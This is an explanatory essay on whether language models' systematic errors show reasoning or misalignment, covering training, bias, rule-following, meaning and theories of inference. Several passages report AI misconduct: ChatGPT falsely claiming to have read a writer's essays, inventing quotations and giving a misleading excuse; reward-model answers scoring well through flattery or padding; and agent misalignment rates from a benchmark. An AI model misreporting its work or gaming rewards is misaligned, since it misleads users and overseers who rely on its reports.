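# Systematic error, reasoning and misalignment in language models

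## Language models and the two questions about their errors

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is, and produces new text by repeatedly adding a likely fragment. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do "agents" that write code, search the web or operate other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the models' abilities "jagged" because the leading systems match experts on graduate-level science questions but still sometimes give false information and fail at some basic tasks.

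Many of these failures are systematic. Questions of the same kind draw wrong answers of the same kind, and some people who act on those answers are harmed. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether a patterned error is a sign that the system reasons, though badly, or is only a product of statistics. They also disagree about whether to call the resulting harm misalignment, the field's word for a mismatch between what an AI system does or aims at and what people meant it to do or aim at. Both disputes depend partly on how a model comes to behave as it does, and so on how developers make one.

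### How developers make a language model

A neural network consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number called its weight. The weights determine the network's output for a given input. A training algorithm sets the weights automatically. It runs an example through the network, measures the error with a formula called the loss function, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

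In pretraining, the examples are text: websites, books, articles and computer code, often trillions of words. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network computes a probability for each token that could come next, given those before it:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the example "To be or not to", after which a trained model might assign the highest probability to "be". The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next in the text. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The average loss over a large body of text is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the frequencies in that text. Truth affects the result only to the extent that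 people write true continuations more often than false ones.

To predict well, a network has to use more than the last word or two. Nearly all current language models use an architecture called the transformer, whose attention mechanism lets the network combine information from many earlier tokens at once. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the model connect "it" with "class" rather than "student".

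Pretraining produces a base model, which does little more than continue text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, states, "A base model does not answer you." Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because web pages often contain lists of them. Developers turn the base model into an assistant by post-training, which usually combines several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to imitate good responses to sample instructions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of the model's answers and pick the better one. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) explains that a separate reward model usually learns from those comparisons and then scores new answers in place of people. *What Broke & Why* notes the weakness of this method, which is that the scores come from a model, so answers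 can score highly through padding or flattery. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or whether code passes its tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

A pattern of error can therefore come from the training text, the sample answers, the preferences of the people who compared responses, or a check of only the final result. Knowing the source helps to fix the error, but it does not show whether the finished model reasons.

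Recent models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text produced before the final answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) traces this to a prompting trick from 2022. Users found that models did better on simple logic and arithmetic if the prompt contained worked examples or an instruction to think step by step. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers trained models to produce such text without being asked. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can break a problem into steps and use more computation on it. Developers call these models "reasoning models". The name fits the training and the format of the output, but researchers still dispute how far the written steps correspond to the process that produces the answer.

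### "It only predicts the next word"

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the common inference that a language model cannot reason because it only predicts the next word, one token at a time. They argue that this inference ignores post-training, which optimises the network for work other than predicting text, and that it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. The second mistake seems more serious, because it would undermine the argument even for a base model, which has had no post-training. A network trained only to predict text may have learned a procedure for translation or arithmetic if that procedure lowered the loss. Finding out whether it did requires examining the trained network, because this cannot be inferred from the loss function.

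The same form of argument would also rule out cognition in brains, since brain activity can be described as a collection of neural firings. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) quotes an earlier statement of the fallacy by Millière and Buckner, who use this example. They also accept that a deflationary description can support a sceptical conclusion if there is evidence that a system fitting the description is incapable of the capacity in question. Complexity theory could in principle supply such evidence, because it gives provable limits on what a transformer can compute under stated constraints. But those limits apply to particular problems and architectures, and the slogan about the next word does not establish any limit of this kind.

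In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) accept that language models predict tokens but deny that this is all they do. Suppose that one model answers questions about baseball and another gives advice on baking. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone cannot explain why the baseball model can name pitchers from the 1970s but is of little use on how to whisk an egg. They also argue that a product can gain a new function when its makers develop it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but became a toy after children played with it and the makers added colours and moulds. WD-40 began as a product for displacing water. People now use it as a lubricant too, but on this view it remains a water displacer because the makers, as far as the three philosophers can tell, never reworked the basic formula for lubrication. Chatbots resemble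 Play-Doh, because developers went on to optimise them for answering questions and giving advice.

This is a good argument about what a chatbot is for, but it doesn't show how the chatbot fulfils that purpose. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds an intelligent conversation by looking up its replies in a gigantic table of every possible exchange. A firm could build and refine such a machine as an adviser, and it would never reason about anything. Also, not everyone who uses the slogan draws the sceptical conclusion. Grzankowski and his co-authors take the view they oppose from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who writes of next-token prediction that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". But in the same passage Shanahan says that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before.

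Sceptics have a better argument than the slogan. As Millière and Buckner set it out, models succeed by interpolation on tasks close enough to their training examples but fail to generalise reliably beyond them. In support, sceptics cite cases where superficially rewording a task makes performance collapse. Experiments can test whether this claim is true of trained models, and the argument does not rely on the redescription fallacy.

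### An invented case, and two questions

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a hospital trains a triage program on its past emergency records. The program reads a patient's recorded symptoms and outputs either "admit" or "send home", without writing any reasoning. Later tests show that it sends home 30% of women having a heart attack and 10% of men having one. This difference arose because staff had underrated women's symptoms for years, and training rewarded the program for agreeing with their recorded decisions.

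The training met its own objective. A program that gave women's symptoms the weight they deserved would have agreed with the records less often and scored worse. But the women were still harmed, and the harm followed a pattern.

The reasoning question is whether an error like this shows that the system reasons. Someone might say it does, because the program moves from a description of symptoms to a conclusion about urgency and gets it wrong in a consistent way, which suggests a faulty rule. Someone else might reply that the program has only learned a correlation. The misalignment question is whether the harm can count as misalignment even though it came from learned statistical patterns, without explicit reasoning or a stable goal. People disagree here about what "misalignment" covers and about whom or what to hold responsible.

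Whether a language model's systematic errors come from faulty reasoning and whether they make it misaligned are separate questions, and answering one doesn't settle the other. People tend to confuse them, as if a system had to think before it could be misaligned. Two cardiologists might agree that a program does not reason, but disagree about whether it is misaligned. The hospital wanted the program to find heart attacks, and it systematically misses them in women. One cardiologist calls it misaligned for that reason. The other reserves "misaligned" for systems that pursue the wrong ends, and calls the program badly made. If both came to accept that the error reveals a faulty inference, they would still disagree about misalignment, because a poor inference can serve a good aim, as it does when a conscientious doctor gets a diagnosis wrong.

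If patterned error is too weak as evidence to show that a system reasons, the system may still reason. Other evidence may settle the question.

Published work already answers the two questions separately. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test suite for misalignment in AI agents, applies the term "misaligned" to actions even when the model displays little or no strategic reasoning. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached a misalignment rate of 54.6 per cent under the suite's full conditions and displayed full reasoning in only 30 per cent of its responses. If both percentages refer to the same set of responses, at least 24.6 per cent of them were misaligned without full reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 displayed full reasoning in 99.8 per cent of responses and was almost never misaligned. These figures cover only reasoning that appeared in the output, so they do not rule out reasoning that left no written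 trace.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, answers no to both questions. He holds that to reason, a speaker must undertake commitments that others can challenge, and must answer for them. Language models have no such standing, so he regards a model's false statement as fluent text without any entitlement behind it, not as a failure of reasoning. For the same reason, he rejects the view that alignment means bringing a machine's goals into line with human ones, and describes it instead as "constraint engineering within human institutions". In the hospital's case, the people who chose the records and installed the program would bear all the responsibility. Fenoglio acknowledges that no behavioural evidence could meet his criterion, because it concerns standing in a social practice rather than capability. Experiments on models therefore cannot count for or against his position.

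The choice of description matters in practice. Grzankowski and colleagues remark that if everyone thought of language models as mere token predictors, it would be hard to see how anyone could blame the models for biased outputs, but if the models are advice givers, people can hold them to the standards for advice. Fenoglio would resist this last step, and might say that people can hold the advice to a standard and still direct their complaint to the hospital rather than the model.

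### Working definitions

Four terms carry most of the argument, and researchers contest every one of them.

Reasoning is inference, in one or more steps, aimed at settling a question. An inference is a transition from some thoughts or representations to another that they are supposed to support. Philosophers disagree about what "support" requires. Some say the reasoner must take the premises to justify the conclusion, while others accept a suitable kind of computation. Thinking may not even require reasoning. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, argue that if language models think at all, they probably do so only by association, in a way that is neither rational nor irrational. On that view, one should hesitate to call the triage program's treatment of women irrational, because the word applies only to systems capable of some rationality. *The Problem of Apparently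 Irrational AI* (2026) compares this difficulty with one that social scientists have long faced when studying strange behaviour in other cultures, and recommends their pragmatic methods for deciding when to call behaviour irrational and when a non-rational explanation is better.

Pattern matching means responding to an input according to how closely it resembles patterns learned from data, so the input's particular content matters as well as its abstract form. The triage program seems a clear case. Humans can both match patterns and reason. A doctor who recognises a heart attack at a glance, for example, can also work through a list of alternatives. Yet people often use the term dismissively, as though anything that matches patterns could not also reason.

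A goal is a state that a system tends to bring about across varied circumstances. People disagree about whether the system must also represent that state internally. The triage program does not have the goal of keeping women out of the wards in this sense, because nothing in it would adjust to restore the old numbers if nurses began to overrule it. Someone with a looser notion could still say its goal is to agree with the records. Millière and Buckner cite the philosopher Leonard Dung, who finds a degree of goal-directedness in language models because they pursue objectives such as accurate text prediction. Under a notion this loose, every trained system has a goal by virtue of its training, so having such a goal does not help to distinguish misaligned systems from others.

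Finally, misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system does or aims at and what people meant it to do or aim at. Some definitions count conduct, and others count aims. The program is misaligned in its conduct if the hospital meant it to detect heart attacks rather than imitate its staff. To apply a definition based on aims, we need to identify an aim of the program's to compare with the hospital's. Under the looser notion of a goal, the program aims at most to agree with the records, which is exactly what the hospital trained it to do.

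## What makes an error systematic

Whether the triage program makes an error depends on the standard we compare its output with. When it sends home a woman who is having a heart attack, its output is medically wrong but matches what the hospital's staff would have recorded. Every claim of error involves a comparison with some standard, even if the speaker doesn't state it. The height of the liquid in a thermometer, for example, is neither right nor wrong until somebody treats it as a reading of the temperature.

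### Candidates for the standard

Truth is the obvious candidate for a standard of error. A reading of 22 degrees is wrong if the temperature is 20. We can apply this standard to a thermometer, a doctor or a chatbot without knowing how any of them came about. But it only applies to things that represent the world as being some way, and it doesn't help us decide which things those are. If a wave happens to leave the marks "2 + 2 = 5" on a beach, the marks are not an error, because they don't represent anything.

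For most artefacts, the designer's intention fills this gap. The maker of the thermometer meant its scale to show the temperature, so a reading can be false. But people's intentions can conflict, and they do not cover every case. The hospital's managers wanted a program that finds heart attacks, while the engineer who built it may have intended only to reproduce the staff's decisions. A language model's developers intend it to give accurate answers in general, but they have no intention about most of the individual sentences it produces.

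Some philosophers appeal to function instead. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan argues that a thing's proper function is, roughly, the effect that explains why things of its kind survived and spread. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, so it counts as defective even though nobody designed it. Fred Dretske argues in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that learning can also create functions, within a single lifetime. An internal state acquires the function of indicating something when it comes to control behaviour because it indicates that thing. This approach seems well suited to neural networks, since training keeps weight changes that reduce the loss.

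However, a history of selection often fits more than one function. Dretske's earlier paper "Misrepresentation" (1986) discusses bacteria in the northern hemisphere that contain tiny magnets. The magnets steer them towards magnetic north, which is also downwards there, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. Bacteria moved to the southern hemisphere swim up and die. Their magnets have misrepresented where oxygen-free water is if their function is to indicate it, but have worked correctly if their function is to indicate magnetic north.

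The triage program raises the same problem, because agreeing with the records and detecting heart attacks coincided for most patients but not for many women. Its history is easier to establish than that of the bacteria, though, because the engineers wrote down the training objective, which was agreement with the records. Judged by its trained function, the program makes no error when it sends these women home. A base model that repeats a popular misconception as often as people write it also does what pretraining selected it to do. Counting such outputs as successes may help to explain them, but that standard alone is a poor way to judge whether a system is doing harm.

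The remaining candidate is a rule that the system itself follows. To apply it, we have to know that the system actually follows the rule and does not just behave as if it did, which is hard to establish even for a pocket calculator.

### Constant error and scatter

Once there is a standard, one can ask whether departures from it are systematic. Suppose the true temperature is 20 degrees. Thermometer A always reads 22, and thermometer B alternates between 18 and 22. A common measure of error is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between the readings and the true value. It is 4 for both thermometers, because every reading is off by 2 degrees and the square is 4 whether the reading is too high or too low.

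The two thermometers differ in how that total divides:

mean squared error = (average reading − true value)² + average of (reading − average reading)²

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The formula holds because each error is the sum of two differences, the reading minus the average reading and the average reading minus the true value. Squaring the sum gives the two squares plus a cross term, which averages to zero because the readings' deviations from their own average cancel out. A's readings average 22, so its squared bias is 4 and its variance is 0. B's readings average 20, so its squared bias is 0 and its variance is 4. Most instruments have some of both. A thermometer that alternated between 21 and 23 would have a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1, for a total of 5.

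Averaging many readings corrects B's error but not A's. A's owner can't discover the fault by repeating the measurement, because the readings all agree. The owner needs a second source of information about the temperature, and can then correct A by subtracting 2. Researchers have applied the same division of error to repeated answers from language models. Asking a chatbot the same question ten times shows how much its answers vary, but ten matching answers may all be wrong.

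Thermometer A errs systematically, perhaps because the factory printed its scale two degrees out, but it does not reason. Systematic error alone therefore does not show that a system is reasoning. Someone who thinks that a language model's errors reveal reasoning needs more specific evidence than the fact that they recur in one direction.

Whether an error counts as systematic also depends on how one groups the cases. If one takes only every other reading from thermometer B, the error is constant, so it is all bias and no variance. In the triage example, if equal numbers of men and women arrive with heart attacks, the miss rates of 30% for women and 10% for men average 20%. An inspector who never separated the patients by sex would see only that 20% and would not learn that three quarters of the missed patients are women.

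### Bias as departure from a norm

In statistics, bias is a number, but people also call referees, newspapers and admissions policies biased. *Bias* (Kelly, 2022) treats a bias as a systematic departure from a norm or standard of correctness, an account meant to cover all of these uses. A biased coin departs from the standard of a fair coin, and a biased referee departs from impartiality. Kelly distinguishes a pejorative sense of the word, for departures from genuine norms, from an innocuous sense that applies to coins and dice. Thermometer A would be biased in the innocuous sense. *Comments on Kelly* (Berker, 2025) argues that we should not posit this second sense. If Berker is right, "biased thermometer" is a misuse of the word outside statistics, though the thermometer's statistical bias is calculated the same way.

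A more serious worry is that the account covers too much. The review of *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a basketball referee who always penalises the attacker for a collision the defender caused, and does so equally often for both teams. The calls depart from the rules in a patterned way, but the referee seems incompetent rather than biased. The reviewer also sees no bias in a person who regularly makes the logical mistake of inferring "P" from "if P then Q" and "Q". Kelly acknowledges similar difficulties about people who make systematic mistakes in long division. He responds that he is giving an explication, a sharpened concept that captures what is theoretically important and may depart from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer replies that errors of logic are not marginal. It seems right to keep "systematic error" as the wider term and to reserve "bias", outside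 statistics, for something narrower.

The triage program is a clearer case, but the verdict still depends on the norm. The reviewer denies that accuracy is a genuine norm of belief. People who once believed the sun goes round the earth had fitted their beliefs to misleading evidence, and this did not make them biased. Someone could defend the program in the same way, since it fitted its outputs to the only evidence it received, but this defence fails against a norm of fairness. The reviewer accepts that an unbiased judge or policy must treat relevantly similar cases in relevantly similar ways, and the program sends home women who are as ill as men it admits. The hospital also cannot blame misleading evidence if it could have checked the records against what later happened to the patients.

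### Bias that nothing in the system represents

A bias can be present without an explicit prejudiced belief. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) describes three evaluators who each reject a woman, Mary, for graduate study in mathematics. Mr. T has written books arguing that women are worse at abstract thought. Ms. O professes egalitarian principles but finds that Mary somehow seems less suitable. MatGPT is a program that learned from data about which past students had successful careers, and it computes how similar a new applicant is to those successful students, most of whom were men. Only Mr. T explicitly believes that women are bad at mathematics, but all three go from the information that Mary is a woman to the conclusion that she is unsuitable.

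Johnson therefore identifies a bias by its function. Evidence usually fits several conclusions, and a bias is whatever systematically guides a system to one of them. In a harmless example from human vision, a flat picture of shaded circles is compatible with bumps, hollows or a flat surface, and the visual system settles on one interpretation by assuming that light comes from above. Different mechanisms can perform this function, and the system need not represent the bias. Johnson gives the example of a chess player who thinks about every move but not the pattern that emerges from them, and is surprised when an opponent complains that they always bring the queen out early.

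The triage program fits this description closely. Its weights could give little importance to nausea and fatigue, if the women in the records reported these more often and the staff dismissed them, without containing anything that corresponds to "women's symptoms matter less". Deleting the patient's sex from the input would leave the bias in place, because the symptoms correlate with sex. Johnson calls this the proxy problem, and applies it to people too. An evaluator who looks only at test scores, and deliberately avoids learning an applicant's gender, may still be biased against women if unequal access to preparation explains the scores.

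Kelly disagrees with Johnson about what unites biases. In his reply to critics, *In Defense of Bias* (2025), he argues that many paradigm cases of bias do not involve evidence that fits several conclusions. A referee who clearly saw a foul but ignored it out of loyalty seems to be such a case. The disagreement matters little for the triage program, because it both departs from a norm and settles uncertain cases in a consistent direction.

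Johnson describes biases as guiding inductive inference, but on this account a program can have the same bias as a prejudiced doctor without having the doctor's thoughts. The program's transitions need only mimic inductions based on group membership, which a similarity calculation can do. Johnson also warns that when a program and a judge both label someone a likely reoffender, they may not have reached that label by the same kind of reasoning.

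### Breaking a rule that one follows

In a stronger sense, making a mistake means breaking a rule one is trying to follow. A child who forgets to carry a digit while adding makes this kind of mistake. The child gets the wrong sum and also fails to do what they were trying to do.

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) shows how hard it is to say what following a rule consists in. Kripke imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57, and defines an odd function, "quus", that agrees with addition on all smaller numbers:

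x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57; otherwise 5

A person is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant quus, a different rule under which they should now say 5. Their past answers fit both rules. Their dispositions do not settle which rule they meant either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, and a list of what someone would say does not separate the mistakes from the correct answers.

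Even for a machine, what counts as an error depends on what the designer intended. Suppose a calculator shows 5 for 68 + 57 because a gear has slipped. Kripke points out that the slipping is as much a part of the machine's physical behaviour as anything else it does. It counts as a malfunction only relative to the program the designer intended the machine to carry out. For a designer who wanted the gear to slip at that point, the same calculator would be working perfectly.

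Whether a language model has malfunctioned depends on which intended function is considered. If a fault in a memory chip alters one of the weights, the hardware has malfunctioned, because the engineers intended the chip to preserve that number. When a model makes an ordinary mistake in addition, the network still performs every multiplication as the engineers intended, and nobody wrote the weights as a procedure for addition. The mistake is a malfunction only of the chatbot as a product, which its developers intended to add correctly. The model is clearly wrong in this sense, but by a standard that its developers and users apply to it.

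A model could also break a rule of its own, if it followed one. A person who writes 5, frowns and crosses it out seems to treat the answer as subject to a rule. Chatbots produce corrections too, but these can themselves be false. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) discusses a 2025 conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT claimed to have read "every word" and quoted lines that she had not written. When she objected, it apologised and said it had been unable to retrieve one of the pieces, which falsely implied that it had read others. Retractions of this kind are weak evidence that a model is following a rule about truth.

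A model would give better evidence of following a rule if it found and corrected its own departures from that rule without prompting, on problems unlike those in its training. Kripke's sceptic would still object that any finite record of behaviour fits many rules, but this objection applies equally to people, so it cannot show that models in particular follow none. In the solution Kripke draws from Wittgenstein, a community counts someone as meaning addition by "plus" if their answers agree with its own often enough. A reliable model might pass that test, though Fenoglio, who requires a speaker to answer for their commitments, would presumably not count it as a member of the community.

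We can say that a system accords with a rule or breaks it without claiming that the system follows the rule. Stone and Stojnić give the example of a chess program, whose outputs people rightly interpret as moves although the program does not intend to obey the rules of chess. If it moved a bishop along a row, the move would still be illegal.

### Whether a chatbot's output can be false

All these comparisons assume that a chatbot's answer means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that it does not. Their premises are that words have a literal meaning on an occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. If both premises are true, a model's output "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is not true, and its output "Lyon is the capital of France" is not false.

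They support the first premise with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita mistakes a baseball bat in the window for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window", while everyone else can see what it is. They think most people would judge that she said something false, which suggests that her intention fixed what "bat" meant. They generalise from this example on the grounds that any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker to one set of conventions. The intention need not be conscious or sophisticated. It is enough that Sita's concept of the animal explains why she used the word.

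They support the second premise by describing how models process text. The tokenizer splits text for efficiency, often at points that do not match units of meaning, and it gives "bat" the same numerical code whether the word means the animal or the club. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in it marks its data as language. Training rewards only prediction. They also imagine a community whose language, English*, has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would plausibly have exactly the same weights as one trained on English.

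Hattiangadi and Schoubye think people can still learn from chatbots because they give the output an "ersatz meaning". An ant might by chance leave a trail in the sand that looks like a sentence, and a passer-by could read it as if a competent speaker had written it. Readers do the same with a chatbot's output, usually to their benefit. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can therefore describe hallucinations, the fluent fabrications of language models, as sentences that are false "on their most natural interpretation", meaning that what a reader would reasonably take from them is false.

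Stone and Stojnić accept that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but they reject the first premise. A speaker who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae may say "Rats belong to the family Felidae" by a slip of the tongue. The sentence is false rather than meaningless, and would lose points in a quiz, even though the speaker never intended to say "rats". In another of their examples, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for the doctor's child that says "Don't forget the test at 4pm." It would be bizarre to tell the nurse that the message only seemed to mean something. They argue that a word has its ordinary meaning if the process that produced it selected an item with the right causal history, going back through other speakers to the word's origin. Models acquire their words from texts with such a history. Critics who accuse a chatbot of inventing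 quotations also assume that its words have their ordinary meanings, since otherwise it would have made no claim about anyone's text.

This account can handle Sita's bat, because her mind selected the word for the animal. It also weakens part of the argument about tokens. The initial code for "bat" is the same everywhere, but a transformer then computes a representation that depends on the surrounding text, and Stone and Stojnić cite evidence that these representations distinguish the senses of a word. English* doesn't seem to be a problem for their view either, because if history fixes meaning, two models with identical weights can mean different things by the same output.

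The slips are less decisive than they look, though, because the speaker who said "rats" and the doctor both still intended to speak English and to tell someone something. These cases show that meaning can depart from a particular intention, not that it can exist where there were never any intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a related point about photocopies. They agree that photocopies are meaningful, but a photocopy of a book preserves what its author meant, while a language model does not copy its sources and often produces sentences that nobody has written. Stone and Stojnić need their causal account of words to apply to these new sentences too, and that account is more controversial than the judgement that a slip of the tongue can be false.

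The two views differ over whether the model has produced a falsehood or only a text from which readers derive one. They agree on how a competent reader would interpret a chatbot's answers, so a tester who counts the false ones would get the same figures for bias and variance on either view. The question hardly arises for the triage program, because its designers decided what "send home" would mean, much as a railway's operators decide what an automatic departure board will mean, and the staff act on it accordingly.

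## What counts as inference

An error of reasoning is a faulty inference. To recognise one, we need to know what separates an inference from the other ways in which one thought can lead to another. Two small arguments about the weather will serve as test cases. The valid one has the form that logicians call modus ponens:

If it rained last night, the streets are wet. It rained last night. So the streets are wet.

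The invalid one has the form called affirming the consequent:

If it rained last night, the streets are wet. The streets are wet. So it rained last night.

The premises of the second argument could both be true and its conclusion false, for instance if a cleaning lorry had sprayed the streets.

Someone could have all three thoughts in either argument without inferring anything, because thoughts can simply follow one another. Nor is it enough for the premises to cause the conclusion. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, borrows an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. A man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee, which stains his shirt, so he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. The first belief helped to cause the second, but he did not infer the second from the first. One thought can also cause another directly without any inference. A habitually depressed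 man's thought that he is having fun may lead straight to the thought that there is much suffering in the world, although he does not regard the first as a reason for the second.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian thinks the depressed man's transition lacks what he calls taking. Under his taking condition, a thinker infers q from p only if they take the presumed truth of p to support q, and judge q for that reason. The premises can be false, since the thinker only has to presume that they are true. The reasoning can also be bad, since the thinker can be wrong about whether p supports q.

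Both weather arguments can therefore be inferences. Someone who concludes from the wet streets that it must have rained wrongly takes the premises to guarantee the conclusion. But someone who thinks the wet streets only make rain more likely may be reasoning well. Boghossian counts the condition's ability to explain this difference in its favour. A mathematician should worry on hearing that an argument is not deductively valid, but a scientist need not if they claimed only that the evidence made the conclusion probable.

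The main reason for the condition is that inferring seems to be something a person does to work out what their beliefs support. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, connects this with responsibility. We can criticise someone for a hasty or biased inference, but misreading someone's facial expression is more like suffering a visual illusion. The condition also explains why some inferences seem impossible. Nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, because without the long proof an ordinary person cannot see the axioms as supporting it.

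It is harder to say what taking is. It could be the belief that if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895) shows the problem with treating this belief as another premise. Carroll uses an example from geometry, but the rain argument works as well. The tortoise accepts that it rained, and that if it rained the streets are wet, but asks why it has to accept that the streets are wet. Achilles asks it to grant that if those two statements are true, the streets are wet. The tortoise adds this to the list and asks why anyone who accepts all three statements has to accept the conclusion. Achilles now needs a fourth statement, then a fifth, and so on without end. At some point a thinker has to move from the premises to the conclusion without adding another premise.

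The belief might instead stay in the background. Boghossian objects that we would then have to explain how a background belief differs from a premise. The natural answer is that the thinker bases the conclusion on the premises and not on the background belief, but the account was supposed to explain basing.

Boghossian finds it more promising to say that the thinker follows a rule. A person who follows modus ponens can apply it to rain and to exotic kinds of space-time they barely understand. But this leads to another regress. Suppose someone has a rule of answering every email immediately. To follow it, they have to grasp what it requires, notice that an email has arrived, and conclude that they must answer it. That last step is an inference. If every inference involves following a rule, and following any rule involves an inference, nobody can ever begin to infer. Boghossian's tentative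 way out is to accept rule-following as a basic capacity that we cannot analyse further. This stops the regress, but it gives us little to look for when we want to know whether an animal or a machine follows a rule.

The other common complaint is that the condition demands too much sophistication. Boghossian describes a child playing hide-and-seek who sees his friend's bicycle against a tree. The child thinks his friend would not have left it there if he were hiding behind the tree, and concludes that his friend must be behind the hedge. This looks like reasoning, but a child may have no concept of a premise or of one belief justifying another. Animals would be even less likely to meet the condition. In later work, Boghossian acknowledges that even an adult who makes the rain inference quickly does not seem to be in any state of taking.

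Boghossian limits his account to conscious, voluntary reasoning by a person, which excludes unconscious thought. To show why this kind of reasoning matters, he imagines that conclusions simply came to us, perhaps with a feeling that they were right. A fully rational person would still have to ask whether to endorse them, and that would require reasoning they could follow from beginning to end. This is a good reason to think that such reasoning exists, but it doesn't show that no other process counts as inference.

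Several philosophers would give up the taking condition. Wright (2012) does so in his reply to Boghossian, and Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition cannot explain all the knowledge we ordinarily think we gain by inference. Kietzmann (2018), in *Inference and the taking condition*, rejects several ways to rescue it, including the appeal to rules.

*Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) argues that the taking condition seems plausible because it appears to explain why it would be very odd to infer from the rain that the streets are wet while judging that the rain gives no reason to think so. This is similar to the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it", known as Moore's paradox. *Metacognition of inferential transitions* proposes that inference involves a feeling that the conclusion follows, which is less than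 a belief that the premises support the conclusion but more than the premises merely causing it. Psychologists have found that similar feelings help to monitor and steer many other mental processes.

### A logical rule built into the system

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, start with the unconscious cases that Boghossian leaves out. Suppose you are absorbed in a book and don't consciously notice the front door opening. A moment later you believe that your roommate is home. Your landlord is usually the one who opens the door, so association should have made you think of him. But you know he is abroad, and you seem to have used that fact without being aware of it.

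They call the basic kind of inference a bare inferential transition. A transition from state A to state B is one if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. A and B are discursive, which means that they have parts in the way that a sentence has words.
2. The system's architecture contains a rule, and A fits the "if" half of the rule and B the "then" half because of how their parts are arranged.
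3. No intervening factor is responsible for the transition.

The sentence "Bananas are often yellow" has a correct division into parts, unlike a picture of a banana, which we can cut anywhere and each piece will still show some of the scene. The rule in the second condition has to be formal, so it cannot depend on what the parts mean, except for logical words such as "if" and "not". For example, a rule that leads from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow" would also lead from "Rex is a small dog" to "Rex is a dog". A system that always went from "It is raining" to "The streets are wet" as a fixed routine would not be inferring, because its rule would not be a logical one.

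This account avoids Carroll's regress. The thinker does not have to believe that modus ponens is valid, or represent the rule at all, because the mind is built to move from the premises to the conclusion. Saying that the architecture contains a rule means that the system would conform to the rule if nothing interfered, though it may seldom do so in practice.

In support, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2012). Participants saw a statement "If p then q" for two and a half seconds. They then saw p for a twentieth of a second, hidden between other images so that they weren't aware of it, and this made q easier for them to process. When other participants saw q in the same hidden way, p did not become easier to process, although it had also just appeared in the statement. Associations tend to run in both directions, so a mere association between p and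 q should have helped both groups. The result suggests that people carry out modus ponens automatically but do not automatically affirm the consequent. Because the finding concerns adult humans and simple conditionals, it is better evidence that unconscious inference exists than that all inference takes this form.

The valid weather argument is therefore a standard example of a bare inferential transition. The invalid one could have several causes. Gottlieb and colleagues point out that affirming the consequent is also a formal rule, because it applies to any subject matter. A mind could in principle have this rule built into its architecture, and would then infer badly. But a person who thinks of rain on seeing wet streets may only be associating the two, which is not inference.

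One way to tell an inference from an association is to see what changes the transition. If you discover that bananas are red and that someone has tricked you into thinking they are yellow, you will stop inferring that something is yellow from its being a banana. Evidence like this doesn't change an association, which weakens through conditioning, for example when one of the two things repeatedly appears without the other.

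The account also includes a kind of mistake called a misinference. This concept relies on the distinction between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion. A person with some kinds of aphasia still knows English but cannot produce a sentence because of brain damage. Similarly, someone whose mind contains the rule of modus ponens might still have the rule after a blow to the head, but reach an absurd conclusion because the injury prevented the mind from carrying it out.

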